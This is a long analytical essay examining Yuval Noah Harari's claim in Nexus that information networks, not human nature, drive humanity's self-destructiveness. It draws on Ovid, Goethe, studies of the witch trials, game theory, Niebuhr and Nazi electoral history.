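# Harari's claim in Nexus that information networks, not human nature, make humanity self-destructive

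## What Harari wrote, and the two fables he rejects

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian whose popular books, including *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*, have sold more than 50 million copies in 65 languages. He has a doctorate from Oxford, has lectured at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and is a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In September 2024 he published *Nexus: A Brief History of Information Networks from the Stone Age to AI*. Its main claim is that humans endanger themselves because of how their large societies handle information, not because individuals are greedy or proud.

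The book's opening exists in slightly different versions. The Guardian printed an extract on 24 August 2024, a little over two weeks before Fern Press published the British hardback and Random House published the American one. Vintage published a paperback in 2025 with some updated text and a new afterword of about a dozen pages.

In the prologue to *Nexus*, Harari doubts that *Homo sapiens*, the "wise human", has lived up to its name. Over 100,000 years people have gained enormous power, yet he sees them close to ecological collapse, developing AI that they may fail to control, and stockpiling weapons while international cooperation gets harder. "If we Sapiens are so wise, why are we so self-destructive?" he asks. He also asks why people remain as open to delusion as their ancestors were, despite having learned a great deal about DNA and distant galaxies. He cites Nazism and Stalinism as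 examples of collective madness in modern societies.

Harari answers, "Our problem, then, is a network problem." He writes that people become powerful by cooperating in large networks, but that "the way these networks are built predisposes us to use that power unwisely".

An information network is a large group of people, and now also machines, held together by the stories, documents and messages its members exchange. Examples include the Catholic Church, which has 1.4 billion members, and global trade, which includes nearly everyone alive.

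This idea uses an unusual definition of "information", which Harari gives in the 2024 hardback of *Nexus* as "whatever connects different points into a network". In one of his examples, from the First World War, Sarah Aaronsohn, a commander in a Jewish spy ring in Ottoman Palestine, signalled to British ships by opening or closing a shutter in a house above the Mediterranean. Ottoman soldiers could see the shutter too, but to them it was only a shutter. It became information because it linked the spies to the ships.

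Under this definition, information does not have to be true. A horoscope that brings two lovers together counts as information, and so does a marching song, which cannot be true or false. Harari grants that accurate reports also connect people, as when 600 million watched the moon landing in 1969, but he denies that accuracy is what makes something information.

Harari introduces his fables by saying that many traditions have blamed a fatal flaw for tempting people towards powers they cannot handle. The phrase is "fatal flaw in human nature" in the Guardian extract and "fatal flaw in our nature" in the hardback and paperback. The sense hardly changes. In all the versions he is reporting a belief that he is about to dispute, so quoting the "fatal flaw" without the "many traditions" reverses his position.

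The other difference is a point that Harari adds in the paperback, between calling information the glue of networks and discussing the fictions that people have used as glue. He says that people who get bad information will probably make bad decisions, "no matter how wise and kind they personally are". This may be the plainest statement of the thesis in the prologue, since he says outright that decent people can do great harm together. He also uses "information" more loosely here than in chapter 1. "Bad" seems to mean false or misleading, which relies on the everyday sense of "information" that his definition was supposed to replace.

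### Phaethon and the apprentice

Harari uses two old stories to illustrate the view he rejects. In the Greek myth of Phaethon, as Harari tells it, a boy discovers that he is the son of Helios, the sun god, and demands to drive the chariot of the sun to prove it. Helios warns him that no human can control the horses, but gives in when the boy insists. Phaethon rises proudly into the sky and loses control, and the sun veers off course, scorching plants, killing living things and threatening to burn up the earth. Zeus kills him with a thunderbolt, and the gods take charge of the sky again.

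The other story is "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a poem that Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wrote in 1797 and that many people know from the Disney cartoon with Mickey Mouse. An old sorcerer goes out and leaves his apprentice chores such as fetching water. The apprentice enchants a broom to do the work but does not know how to stop it. He chops it in two with an axe, and now two brooms are flooding the workshop. When the sorcerer returns, the apprentice begs for help with the spirits he has summoned, and the sorcerer breaks the spell. Harari writes that the story's lesson is clear: "never summon powers you cannot control."

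He then objects that both stories leave people with nothing to do except wait for a god or a sorcerer to save them. He calls this "an extremely dangerous message" because it encourages people to give up responsibility. Later in the prologue, Harari finds the same advice in present-day populism, which promotes distrust of complex institutions and often ends by giving all power to one ambitious leader.

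Harari also objects that the rescuers are human inventions, just like chariots, brooms and algorithms. He says the habit of creating powerful things with unintended consequences began with religion, not the steam engine. Prophets called up spirits that were supposed to bring love and joy, but some, he writes, "ended up flooding the world with blood".

Harari's most important objection for the rest of the book is that in both fables "a single human acquires enormous power" and is then corrupted by hubris and greed. The audience concludes that the trouble lies in individual psychology. Harari calls this a "crude analysis" because power always comes from cooperation between large numbers of people. If he is right, a story about one boy losing control of a chariot is a poor model for what states, churches and companies do.

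### Whose moral is it?

Several readers have taken "never summon powers you cannot control" for Harari's own advice. The Guardian used the line in its headline as a warning from him. In *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review for the magazine Philosophy Now, Frank S. Robinson (2026) calls Goethe's poem "a guiding metaphor" of the book and says that Harari "draws the lesson". Robinson also mentions large-scale cooperation, but as something that makes an existing problem worse, in effect adding Harari's explanation to the fable's as a complication. For Harari, cooperation is where the power comes from.

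getAbstract's *Uncontrollable Power*, a review from a company that summarises books, also presents the moral as one that Harari applies to religion and AI. It is closer to the text, though, since it reports his point that power comes from cooperation and that no sorcerer is waiting to save the world. (It is less reliable on Goethe. The hundreds of brooms in its summary are Disney's; the poem has two.)

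All of these stop before Harari rejects the two stories. He gives the line as the moral of the poem, but three paragraphs later he writes that the stories "fail to provide useful advice" because they get wrong how humans gain power.

Still, the misreading is easy to make, and Harari is partly responsible for it. He says that the lesson is clear to the apprentice "and to humanity". In the next paragraph he complains that people "have obviously refused to heed their warnings", which would be an odd complaint if he thought the warnings worthless. He also borrows the poem's language, calling drones and chatbots "algorithmic spirits" and presenting his own thesis as an explanation of "our tendency to summon powers we cannot control".

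So he accepts the danger that the fables describe but rejects their account of its cause. That seems the most consistent reading of the passage, and it also explains why he finds the advice useless. "Never summon" is addressed to one apprentice, who could have left the broom alone. If power comes from cooperation among thousands or millions of people, usually nobody is in the apprentice's position, and one person who refuses to join in may change very little. Harari does not spell this out, but he has to assume something like it to share the warning and dismiss the advice.

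### The stories in the original

Harari does not say which version of the Phaethon myth he uses. In the best-known ancient version, from the second book of Ovid's Latin poem *Metamorphoses* (about AD 8), the blame is shared more widely than in Harari's summary.

In Harari's telling, the boy insists until the god relents. In A. S. Kline's translation, *Metamorphoses Book II*, the god is bound by an oath before he hears the request. Phaethon comes to him unsure who his father is and asks for proof. The god embraces him, promises him any favour he likes, and swears to it by the Styx, the underworld river by which the gods take their oaths. Phaethon then asks for the chariot. His father regrets the promise at once ("Your words show mine were rash") and tries at length to dissuade him. He warns that the track is steep, the sky itself is turning, the horses barely obey him, and even Jupiter, the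 Roman Zeus, could not drive them. He offers Phaethon anything else in earth, sea or sky. Phaethon refuses, and the god leads him to the chariot because of his oath.

The disaster therefore needs both a boy who overreaches and an adult who understands the danger completely but has promised to grant whatever the boy asks. An oath that nobody can take back, even when everyone involved can see what is coming, is a fault in the rules as much as in anyone's character. The myth is thus closer to Harari's own kind of explanation than his summary of it suggests.

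"Hubris and greed" doesn't describe either young man very well. Ovid's Phaethon is certainly proud, and he ignores every warning, but he wants to be sure who his father is. Once he has power, it terrifies him rather than corrupting him. In Kline's translation, he grows pale, wishes he had never touched the horses, and drops the reins when he sees the giant Scorpion in the sky.

Goethe's apprentice is vain, since he wants to show that he can work wonders too, but he is hardly greedy. In the text of *Der Zauberlehrling* that the composer Carl Loewe set to music, he wants enough water for a bath, and he orders the broom to stop when the tub is full. The flood comes because he has forgotten the word that would turn the broom back into an ordinary one. Both stories are at least as much about incompetence as about vice. Harari's main objection still applies, because both are still about individuals,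 but he makes the fables' psychology cruder than it is.

Harari's version of the moral needs correcting too. At the end of Goethe's poem, the sorcerer sends the brooms back to their corner and tells them that only their old master can call them forth. Summoning spirits is therefore fine for someone who knows how, and the poem contains no general warning against it. This ending is narrower than the lesson Harari draws, but it supports his complaint about rescuers better than the line he quotes, because power ends up safely back with an expert and there is no suggestion that the apprentice might have managed without one.

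Ovid's gods inspire much less confidence. In Kline's version, the fire has destroyed great cities and turned whole nations to ash by the time Jupiter acts. Earth, choking on the heat, has had to plead with him and point out that his own palace will fall if the poles burn. Order also returns less smoothly than Harari's summary implies. In a later passage of the *Metamorphoses*, the sun god, grieving and angry, refuses to go back to work and says that Jupiter should try the reins himself. Harari's complaint about waiting for a saviour fits Goethe's poem well, but it is hard to read Ovid's story as teaching people to trust the gods.

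Another well-known use of the sorcerer escapes Harari's main objection. In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), about fifty years after Goethe's poem, Marx and Engels compare "modern bourgeois society" to a sorcerer who is "no longer able to control the powers of the nether world". The summoner in their version is a whole society, and the powers are its own means of production and exchange. Society loses control of them in commercial crises, when it produces more than it can sell and then destroys part of its goods and productive capacity. In their account, the crises happen because the productive forces have outgrown the property relations around them, and they would happen even if individual factory owners were free of hubris and greed. The sorcerer himself has lost control, not an apprentice, so there is no master to return and break the spell.

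In his prologue, Harari quotes the *Manifesto*'s opening lines on class struggle as an early source of the view that information is only a weapon in the fight for power, but he does not mention its sorcerer. The omission matters a little, because it makes the move from a flawed person to a flawed society look newer than it is. Marx and Engels had already made that move with the same image. They blame the way society organises property, whereas Harari blames the information that holds society together.

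## The argument that information networks make power dangerous

Harari doesn't set his argument out in steps, but the prologue contains five claims that lead to his conclusion:

1. Human power always comes from cooperation between large numbers of people.
2. Information holds that cooperation together.
3. Large networks keep order by relying on fictions.
4. People who get bad information decide badly, however wise or kind they are.
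5. Networks built on delusions can be very strong, and nothing guarantees that they will collapse.

So humanity's power grows faster than its wisdom. "Fictions" here means shared stories, true or not, that let strangers cooperate, such as religions, nations, money and brands.

The claim about cooperation is the easiest to accept, though "always" is too strong. Harari is plainly right about nuclear arsenals and greenhouse gases, since both take whole industries and governments. But he also lists "doomsday viruses" among the new weapons, and a handful of people might be able to release one without anyone else's consent, though even they would depend on science done by thousands of others.

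### How information and fictions connect people

One of Harari's first examples of information is the message that an army pigeon called Cher Ami carried in October 1918. More than 500 American soldiers were stuck behind German lines in northern France, and American gunners were shelling them because they were mistaken about the battalion's position. Its commander, Major Charles Whittlesey, wrote a note giving his location and pleading with them to stop, and by several accounts he sent it with the pigeon. Cher Ami was badly wounded by a shell but flew forty kilometres in about forty-five minutes, and the gunners changed their aim. The note, which the bird could not understand, connected the battalion to its artillery and helped to save hundreds of men.

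Cher Ami is a slightly awkward example for separating information from truth, because the men survived as a result of Whittlesey getting his position right. A note with the wrong map reference would have connected the battalion to the gunners just as well, but the shells would have kept falling.

In chapter 2 of *Nexus*, Harari explains how people who will never meet can be connected. Friends and relatives form human-to-human chains, in which a villager trusts her neighbour because she knows him, and perhaps trusts his cousin because the neighbour vouches for him. These chains are limited because nobody can know more than a few hundred people well. Harari argues that humans got past this limit with "human-to-story chains", in which each person is connected to a story instead of to every other person. Two Catholics from different continents with no acquaintances in common can raise money for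 a hospital together because both know the same story about Christ. A new believer only has to learn the story, so the network has no obvious maximum size.

In Harari's account, states and churches need bureaucrats as well as stories. He points out that there would be no Bible if church officials hadn't chosen, edited and distributed its texts. Officials also keep tax registers and land records, which are useless unless they are roughly accurate, so large networks rely on both fictions and a lot of mundane facts.

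A bigger difficulty is that "fictions" covers both conventions and false beliefs. A banknote has value because people accept it, and they can spend it without believing anything false. But someone who thinks that a neighbour has made a pact with the devil is mistaken, and may act on that mistake. Harari doesn't distinguish them when he writes of "fictions, fantasies and mass delusions". Every large network plausibly needs conventions such as money and law, but a convention isn't bad information. To show that networks are prone to bad decisions, he needs the stronger claim that they depend on false beliefs about the world.

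His reason for the stronger claim, also in chapter 2, is that fiction unites people more easily than truth does. A storyteller can make a fiction as simple and flattering as the audience likes, whereas the truth is often complicated and painful. A powerful network has to respect some facts, because engineers who ignore physics will build a bomb that doesn't explode, but its leaders can be far more careless about the facts that bear on whether to use the bomb. This step makes the conclusion follow, because the five premises alone show only that a network can be powerful and foolish at once, not that networks tend to be.

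Harari's argument would also explain how regimes with absurd official beliefs can be formidable. He writes that the Axis powers came close to winning the Second World War in late 1941 and early 1942, and that Stalin and his heirs had a reasonable chance of winning the Cold War in the 1950s and 1960s. These examples support the point that nobody can count on such regimes to fail before they do enormous damage. They are weak evidence for the stronger claim that delusion does a network no harm, because both sides eventually lost.

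### The naive view of information

Harari calls the opposite belief the "naive view of information". It holds that more information leads to truth, and that truth leads to both power and wisdom. People who hold this view admit that errors and lies occur, but they think the cure is nearly always more information. They expect thousands of doctors with data on millions of patients to find the cause of an epidemic that one doctor with one patient might misjudge. If the doctors conspire to hide the truth, journalists will expose them. Even racism, they think, is mostly ignorance of biology and history. The view therefore implies that networks built on self-deception should lose to better-informed rivals.

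To show that people believe this, he quotes an 1858 editorial which declared that old hostilities could not survive the telegraph. He also quotes Ronald Reagan, who predicted in June 1989 that "the David of the microchip" would soon bring down totalitarian control.

He then makes a large concession, that on child mortality the naive view "proved to be correct". His example is Goethe's family. The poet was the eldest of seven children, and only he and his sister Cornelia reached the age of seven. Four of his own five children died within two weeks of birth, probably from rhesus disease, which occurs when the parents' blood groups are incompatible. So 3 of the family's 12 children grew up, at a time when about 50% of German children lived to fifteen. By 2020 the figure was 95.6% worldwide and 99.5% in Germany. The death rate from rhesus disease has fallen from about 50% in the 1790s to below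 2%. Harari says that none of this could have happened without collecting and sharing huge amounts of medical data.

Medical progress is hard to treat as a side issue, because the share of children who die before fifteen has fallen from about a half to less than a twentieth. The networks that achieved this contained the same religions, nations and currencies as any others. Whatever predisposes networks to misuse power did not stop them from using it very well in medicine. Harari answers that the same period brought thermonuclear bombs and the destruction of entire habitats. That is true, but a mixed record is not much evidence of a predisposition in either direction.

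The Guardian's review of *Nexus* calls the naive view a straw man, which is partly fair. Reagan predicted that dictators would lose control of the news, not that their subjects would become wise. Harari acknowledges that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who comes closest to the full view, discusses the dangers of technology at length, and he grants that the view is "more nuanced and thoughtful than can be explained in a few paragraphs". But many people believe a weaker version, that lies lose in the long run, and Harari has to refute it to show that delusional networks are as dangerous as he thinks.

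### Printing and the witch hunts

The same review objects that printing made cumulative science possible by letting scholars in distant cities work from identical texts and build on one another's results. Harari's counterexample is the European witch hunts, because printers also produced manuals for finding and convicting witches. Historians estimate that between 1450 and 1750 European authorities prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. If printing helped spread the witch hunts as well as science, a greater supply of books cannot explain why science spreads rather than delusion.

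Doten‑Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, tested whether printed books helped spread witch trials. They studied 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire between 1400 and 1650. About a quarter held a witch trial, and the researchers compared the year of each town's first trial with the publication of 28 editions of *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook that the friar Heinrich Kramer first published in 1487. Kramer described witchcraft as a satanic conspiracy and told judges how to prosecute it, using torture and hearsay if necessary.

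For the average city in a given year, about 1.1 editions of the book had appeared in the previous decade. When 2.8 editions had appeared, the odds of a first trial were about 30% higher. A city was also more likely to hold its first trial if nearby cities had already held trials, or if it had many trading partners.

This fits the claim that bad information leads to bad decisions, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that changed in the same decade could have caused the rise in trials. Distance from the presses is a better test, since nearby cities should have had the book sooner, but Doten‑Snitker and colleagues found no relationship between distance and trials. They reply that books travel well, which may be true, but only five of the nine cities where printers issued the *Malleus* held any trials.

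In *Witch Trials*, Leeson and Russ (2017) attribute the trials mainly to religious competition. They point out that belief in witches was already common in the Middle Ages, and that Pope Alexander IV had to issue a rule in 1258 to prevent prosecutions. In their view, trials became useful after the Reformation, when Catholic and Protestant clergy had to compete for followers and could try witches to advertise their church's power to protect people from Satan.

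To test this, the two economists gathered records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They measured competition by counting 424 battles in Europe's wars of religion. Between 1500 and 1699, each extra battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people being tried. The figure fell to 3% when they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in the same decade. The number of people tried in a decade had no significant link with battles in the next two decades, which makes it somewhat less likely that long-term trends explain the pattern.

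Battles are a crude measure of competition, though. By Leeson and Russ's own count, Switzerland had 4 battles and tried 9,796 people, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369. Doten‑Snitker and colleagues, who also included religious battles in their analysis, found that first trials were more likely after decades with many battles but less likely close to the fighting. Neither team found a clear effect of bad weather, a popular explanation for the hunts.

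Both accounts may be right. Printed manuals could have taught magistrates what a witch was and how to convict one, while religious rivalry gave them a reason to prosecute. But if ordinary people had believed in witches for centuries without large-scale hunts, false beliefs alone cannot have caused the hunts. The interests of the people who ran the courts mattered too, which is a difficulty for a theory that treats information as the main cause.

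The Guardian's point about science and Harari's reply both still hold. Printing could both make science possible and make witch-hunting easier, and which of them flourished depended on what people did to catch mistakes in print.

### Self-correcting mechanisms

Harari's remedy is the self-correcting mechanism, an institution that finds and repairs a network's own errors. His examples include independent courts and peer-reviewed journals. A priest is less likely to be rewarded for finding a mistake in scripture than a scientist, who can make a career by showing that a famous colleague was wrong. Harari therefore describes the mechanisms of the sciences as strong and those of the Catholic Church as weak. He gives the witch hunts as an example of what weak mechanisms can lead to.

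The *Malleus* supports him, since Kramer urged judges to relax the rules that would normally have protected the accused. The geography of the trials fits his argument less well. Spain, Italy and Portugal, where the Catholic Church had the least competition, executed very few witches. Portugal executed seven, according to a historian whom Leeson and Russ quote. Germany and Switzerland, where no single church was in charge, together tried more than 26,000 people. A church that was bad at correcting its doctrines could apparently still keep its courts from hunting witches.

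The remedy also depends on rejecting what Harari calls the "populist view of information". People who hold this view think that information is only a weapon, and that judges, doctors and scientists who claim to seek the truth are really seeking power. If they are right, courts and journals can never correct errors, because they can only serve whoever controls them.

Harari replies that if everyone lies for power, as populists claim, then populists do too. Some populists try to avoid this problem by telling people to trust only their own research, but nobody can collect climate records from the whole world alone. Others turn to scripture, or to a leader who supposedly speaks for the people.

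Harari's own position lies between the naive and the populist views. He thinks there is one reality and statements about it can be true or false, though none can capture all of it. A spy who correctly reported ten thousand Ottoman soldiers in Gaza might still have left out whether most of them were veterans or raw recruits. He also thinks that most information doesn't describe anything, but some does, and people can build institutions that make it more accurate. This position is sensible, but much milder than the claim that large networks predispose humanity to misuse its power. If good institutions can prevent the misuse, the fault lies in particular networks, not in large networks as such.

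Harari also admits that strong self-correcting mechanisms can destabilise a network from within. Judged by longevity, spread and power, he writes, the Catholic Church has perhaps been the most successful institution in history, and the weakness of its self-correcting mechanisms may be part of the reason. This is a problem for his remedy, because if networks that hide their errors tend to outlast those that expose them, self-correcting institutions need some other advantage to survive. They probably have one, since researchers who correct their mistakes build better vaccines and better missiles, but this means that self-correction increases power as well as wisdom.

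### Leaders who already know the dangers

A different objection is that incentives make humanity self-destructive. Harari himself writes that leaders "don't lack information" about ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction, yet they are moving closer to a global war. If they already know about these dangers, it isn't obvious how bad information can be to blame.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to arm or hold back. If only one arms, it gets a payoff of 4, because it can dominate the other, which gets 1. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both arm, each gets 2. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

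| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by arming. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B arms. B is in the same position, so both arm and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government has any false beliefs, and even a guarantee that B would hold back wouldn't change A's choice.

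Each government may want only to keep its own citizens safe, and neither has to be unusually greedy or proud. So Harari is right that the fables put the fault in the wrong place, but he is too quick to narrow "a network problem" to "an information problem". The fault here lies in how the two states' choices affect each other, not in what they know.

Now suppose that both governments prefer peace to domination. Each gets 4 from joint restraint and 3 from arming alone, while the other payoffs stay the same.

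| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A should now hold back if B holds back and arm if B arms, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. On average, restraint is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is more than one half. A false rumour or a misread satellite picture can push *p* below that and lead two peaceful governments into an arms race that neither wanted. Better information could get them out. This is the kind of case Harari has in mind, where decent people do harm because of false beliefs.

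When a state gains most by arming while the other does not, information is useful only if arming is also penalized. If a treaty imposes a penalty of more than 1 on any state that arms, restraint becomes the better choice for both, and inspectors have to find out who has armed. Without the penalty, their reports would only confirm what each side already expected.

Harari could answer that the payoffs come from stories too. A government may value dominance over its neighbour partly because of what its people believe about their nation, and different beliefs might change the payoffs in the first table to those in the second. There is some truth in that, but if "information" includes every story that shapes what people want, no incentive could ever count against his thesis. The thesis also could no longer help anyone decide whether a particular arms race calls for better intelligence or for a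 treaty with penalties.

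## Human nature as the rival explanation

The oldest rival to Harari's thesis is that people are self-destructive by nature, however their information networks are built. Harari thinks he has refuted this explanation, but whether he has depends on what "human nature" means.

"Human nature" can mean personal vices, such as the greed and hubris that Harari finds in the fables. People differ in these vices, and a person can have them without being part of a group. The term can also mean traits that nearly everyone shares and that cause most harm in groups, such as a taste for stories, a habit of obedience, or a reluctance to contradict everyone else in the room.

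The psychologist Solomon Asch measured that reluctance in the early 1950s and described the results in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He asked college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On their own, they chose wrongly less than 1% of the time. When several of Asch's assistants, posing as fellow students, all gave the same wrong answer first, about 37% of the real students' answers were wrong. If one assistant answered correctly, the students made about a quarter as many mistakes. The mistakes came from reluctance rather than from greed or pride. The students brought that reluctance with them, but how many mistakes it caused depended on how Asch had arranged the group.

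### From "individual psychology" to "our nature"

In the prologue, Harari rejects only the explanation based on human vices. "It isn't our individual psychology that causes us to abuse power," he writes. He grants that the worst people are greedy and cruel, but adds that humans are also capable of love and compassion, and asks why a society would give power to its worst members. He notes that most Germans in 1933 were not psychopaths and asks why they voted for Hitler.

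By the end of the book, Harari makes a stronger claim. He says he has argued that "the fault isn't with our nature but with our information networks", in a passage Walter Cummins quotes in his review for the California Review of Books. He goes further in *Why advanced societies fall for mass delusion*, an interview filmed for the website Big Think. He says there that the problem is "in our information" and that humans are "generally good and wise", although he opens his book by doubting the species' wisdom.

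The wider claim doesn't follow from the narrower one. Even if most Germans weren't unusually cruel, they could still, like most people, have been inclined to believe flattering stories and go along with their neighbours.

It also clashes with Harari's account of where large networks came from. In chapter 2, Harari says that a typical chimpanzee community has 20 to 60 members, and that Neanderthals lived in bands of a few dozen that rarely cooperated. About 70,000 years ago, bands of *Homo sapiens* began to trade with one another and spread out of Africa across the world. He thinks this happened because changes in the brain and in language "apparently gave Sapiens the aptitude to tell and believe fictional stories". An evolved aptitude that the whole species shares is a clear example of human nature. Even in the prologue, when Harari says individual psychology is not to blame, he blames in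 the same sentence "the unique way our species cooperates in large numbers", which sounds very much like a fact about the species.

Much of the confusion arises because Harari asks why *Sapiens* are so self-destructive without saying what he is comparing them with. If the question is why *Sapiens* built a hydrogen bomb and Neanderthals didn't, his own answer starts with evolved brains. If it is why Germany in 1933 differed from Germany in 1928, the brains are the same, so something else, perhaps information networks, must explain the difference. But networks can't fully explain why the species is self-destructive, because other species don't have networks of this kind and Harari needs human nature to account for that.

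### Why are people so easily misled?

Cummins objects to the wider claim in his review. He doubts that readers can "forgive our nature" for falling prey to misleading information, and asks, "Why are we so easily misled?" He doesn't develop the point at length, but a good argument supports it. False information has no effect until somebody believes it. In Harari's history, people believe it under both popes and party secretaries, whether it reaches them on parchment or on a phone. If the technology keeps changing but, as Harari himself says, people remain as gullible as before, it is reasonable to suspect that the problem lies with the people who believe it.

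People also choose what their networks contain. Cummins retells one of Harari's examples, the making of the New Testament. Church authorities accepted the First Epistle to Timothy, which tells women to submit, and left out the Acts of Paul and Thecla, in which a woman performs miracles and baptises herself. Cummins thinks that Western attitudes to women might have been very different if they had included Thecla. Blaming the network for what followed doesn't explain why its members preferred one text to the other.

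Harari's view of art and mythology also lends the critics some support. Robinson reports that he thinks much of both is built on "biological dramas" that trigger people's emotions, such as who will be the alpha, us against them, and purity against pollution. If he is right, evolved emotions not only make people gullible but also influence which fictions spread, so a story about a filthy enemy starts with an advantage over one about a tolerable neighbour.

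The best reply is that human nature is the same everywhere, so it can't explain why some societies fare better than others. Portuguese and German judges had the same evolved brains, yet only the Germans hunted witches on a large scale. Disgust at pollution is probably universal, but few societies have built anything like the Indian caste system on it. Working on institutions is also the better way to reduce the danger, because people can reform a court or found a newspaper within a few years, but nobody knows how to make the species less credulous.

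That is a strong reply, but it is about which causes vary and which of them people can change. It doesn't rule out human nature as a cause. Scurvy, for example, depends on both human biology and diet. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans can't, because a gene needed for the last step doesn't work in our species. Sailors living on biscuit and salt meat fell ill while people ashore stayed well, and lemons cured the disease. A ship's dog could have lived on the same rations without getting scurvy, because it made its own vitamin C. Blaming the rations instead of our nature would have helped an admiral prevent scurvy, but it would have been wrong as biology, because the disease required both a lack of vitamin C in the diet and the inability to make it.

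People who design institutions have to know what human nature lacks, just as the admiral had to know what sailors' bodies lacked before he could stock the right food. Cummins thinks that Harari's self-correcting institutions would need a "radical enlightenment in human behavior". That seems too pessimistic. A scientific journal doesn't need humble scientists if it rewards them for finding one another's mistakes. James Madison used this kind of argument to defend the new American constitution's separation of powers in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788). "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and he called government "the greatest of all reflections on human nature".

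Madison's design and Harari's remedy are both based on a fairly low opinion of people. If humans were generally good and wise, they would mostly need accurate news, and courts that can overrule a government would be much less important. Such courts matter because people deceive themselves and like power. Harari's remedy therefore fits his critics' view of human nature better than the view he gives in the interview.

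### Niebuhr and Wilson

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had already argued that decent people do terrible things through groups. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), he sharply distinguished the behaviour of individuals from that of nations, races and classes. In every group he saw "less ability to comprehend the needs of others and therefore more unrestrained egoism". He gave the example of patriotism, which "transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism". A soldier may die for his country out of unselfishness, and his government can use such sacrifices to seize a neighbour's coalfields.

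Niebuhr and Harari agree up to this point, since neither blames the soldier's character, but they disagree about what goes wrong in the group. Niebuhr knew that nations tell themselves flattering lies, but he thought the lies mostly served interests the nations already had. He criticised the philosopher John Dewey and other liberals for blaming injustice on ignorance and expecting education to cure it. He thought a privileged class could understand its position and still refuse to give it up, so "power must be challenged by power". He suggested that Black Americans use boycotts and other nonviolent pressure of the kind Gandhi was using in India, because he didn't expect white Americans to yield to persuasion alone.

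Niebuhr's view seriously challenges Harari's because it also explains how decent people can form destructive groups, without making information the main cause. But if every large group is egoistic, egoism explains no better than human nature does why some groups behave much better than others. Niebuhr also came to think that he had judged individuals too favorably. In *Man's Nature and His Communities* (1965), he passed on a young friend's suggestion that a better title for the earlier book would have been *The Not So Moral Man in His Less Moral Communities*.

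The biologist E. O. Wilson gave human nature a larger role than Harari does. In a public discussion at Harvard in 2009, he said humanity's real problem is that "we have Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and god-like technology". Emotions that evolved in small bands of foragers now influence governments with nuclear weapons. People who repeat the remark often leave out the medieval institutions, which makes Wilson sound further from Harari than he was.

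The reply that worked against Cummins was that a constant can't explain a difference by itself. It doesn't work against Wilson, because a constant can help to explain a growing danger if something else is growing. A man with a quick temper is more dangerous with a rifle than with a stick, even if his temper never changes. Harari opens with a puzzle of this kind when he asks why power has grown so much faster than wisdom. Wilson's answer is that technology accumulates while the emotions of the people using it stay much as they were. Harari needs to show that better information would make those emotions safe, or at least that they matter less than Wilson thought.

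Wilson's formula is much less help in explaining particular cases. In 1933 the Danes and the Germans had the same Palaeolithic emotions and similar technology, but Hitler came to power only in Germany.

### Who voted for Hitler?

Harari's question about 1933 is a good test, but it needs correcting first. The Nazi Party never won a majority in a contested national election. These were its shares of the vote in elections to the Reichstag, the German parliament:

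| Election | Nazi share of the vote |
|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | 43.9% |

Hitler ran for president in 1932 and lost the second round to Paul von Hindenburg by 36.8% to 53.0%. Hindenburg made him chancellor on 30 January 1933 because conservative politicians had persuaded the president that they could control Hitler. The Nazi party had lost ground at the polls less than three months earlier. Before the March election, the police arrested many Communists, and Nazi stormtroopers intimidated opponents, but the Nazis still needed their nationalist allies for a majority.

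A small group of men made the decisive choice to give Hitler power, so German society did not exactly choose to entrust power to its worst members. The men's ambition and overconfidence, personal vices that Harari wants to set aside, explain a good deal of their choice. But they would have had no reason to bargain with Hitler without his many supporters. Some 13.7 million people voted for his party in July 1932, and Harari is right that they can't all have been psychopaths.

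The speed of the Nazis' rise also supports Harari against any explanation from human nature alone, because human nature did not change between 1928 and 1932. But the party's main ideas hadn't changed much either. Hitler had published *Mein Kampf* in 1925 and 1926, and in 1928 almost everyone voted for other parties. The economy had changed, and by early 1932 about 6 million Germans were registered as unemployed. A slump is neither a human trait nor a story, although it can make people more willing to listen to a story about whom to blame.

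Radio gives a more direct test of the role of information. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared places with better and worse access to broadcasts. While the democratic government used political news on the radio to support itself, Nazi popularity grew more slowly where people could receive the broadcasts. After Hitler became chancellor, the broadcasts turned pro-Nazi, and the effect reversed in the campaign for the March 1933 election. Human nature and the technology were the same in both periods, but control of the broadcasts had changed, which is good evidence for Harari. However, the earlier broadcasts only slowed the Nazis down, and the party still grew from a fringe group into the largest in parliament while they were on the air.

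Adena and colleagues also studied the period after the Nazis had consolidated their power. In places with a long history of anti-Semitism, traced through evidence such as medieval pogroms, anti-Semitic broadcasts encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews. The same broadcasts backfired where anti-Semitism had historically been weak. Harari's rule that people who get bad information will probably decide badly therefore leaves out important differences between audiences.

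Human nature can't be what it leaves out, though, since people in both kinds of place had the same nature. The missing factor looks more like local tradition, which parents, priests and neighbours can pass on for centuries. Harari could fairly call that tradition the work of older information networks. He would then have to accept that a network's past can matter more than its current messages, and that replacing false broadcasts with true ones may not undo the damage quickly.

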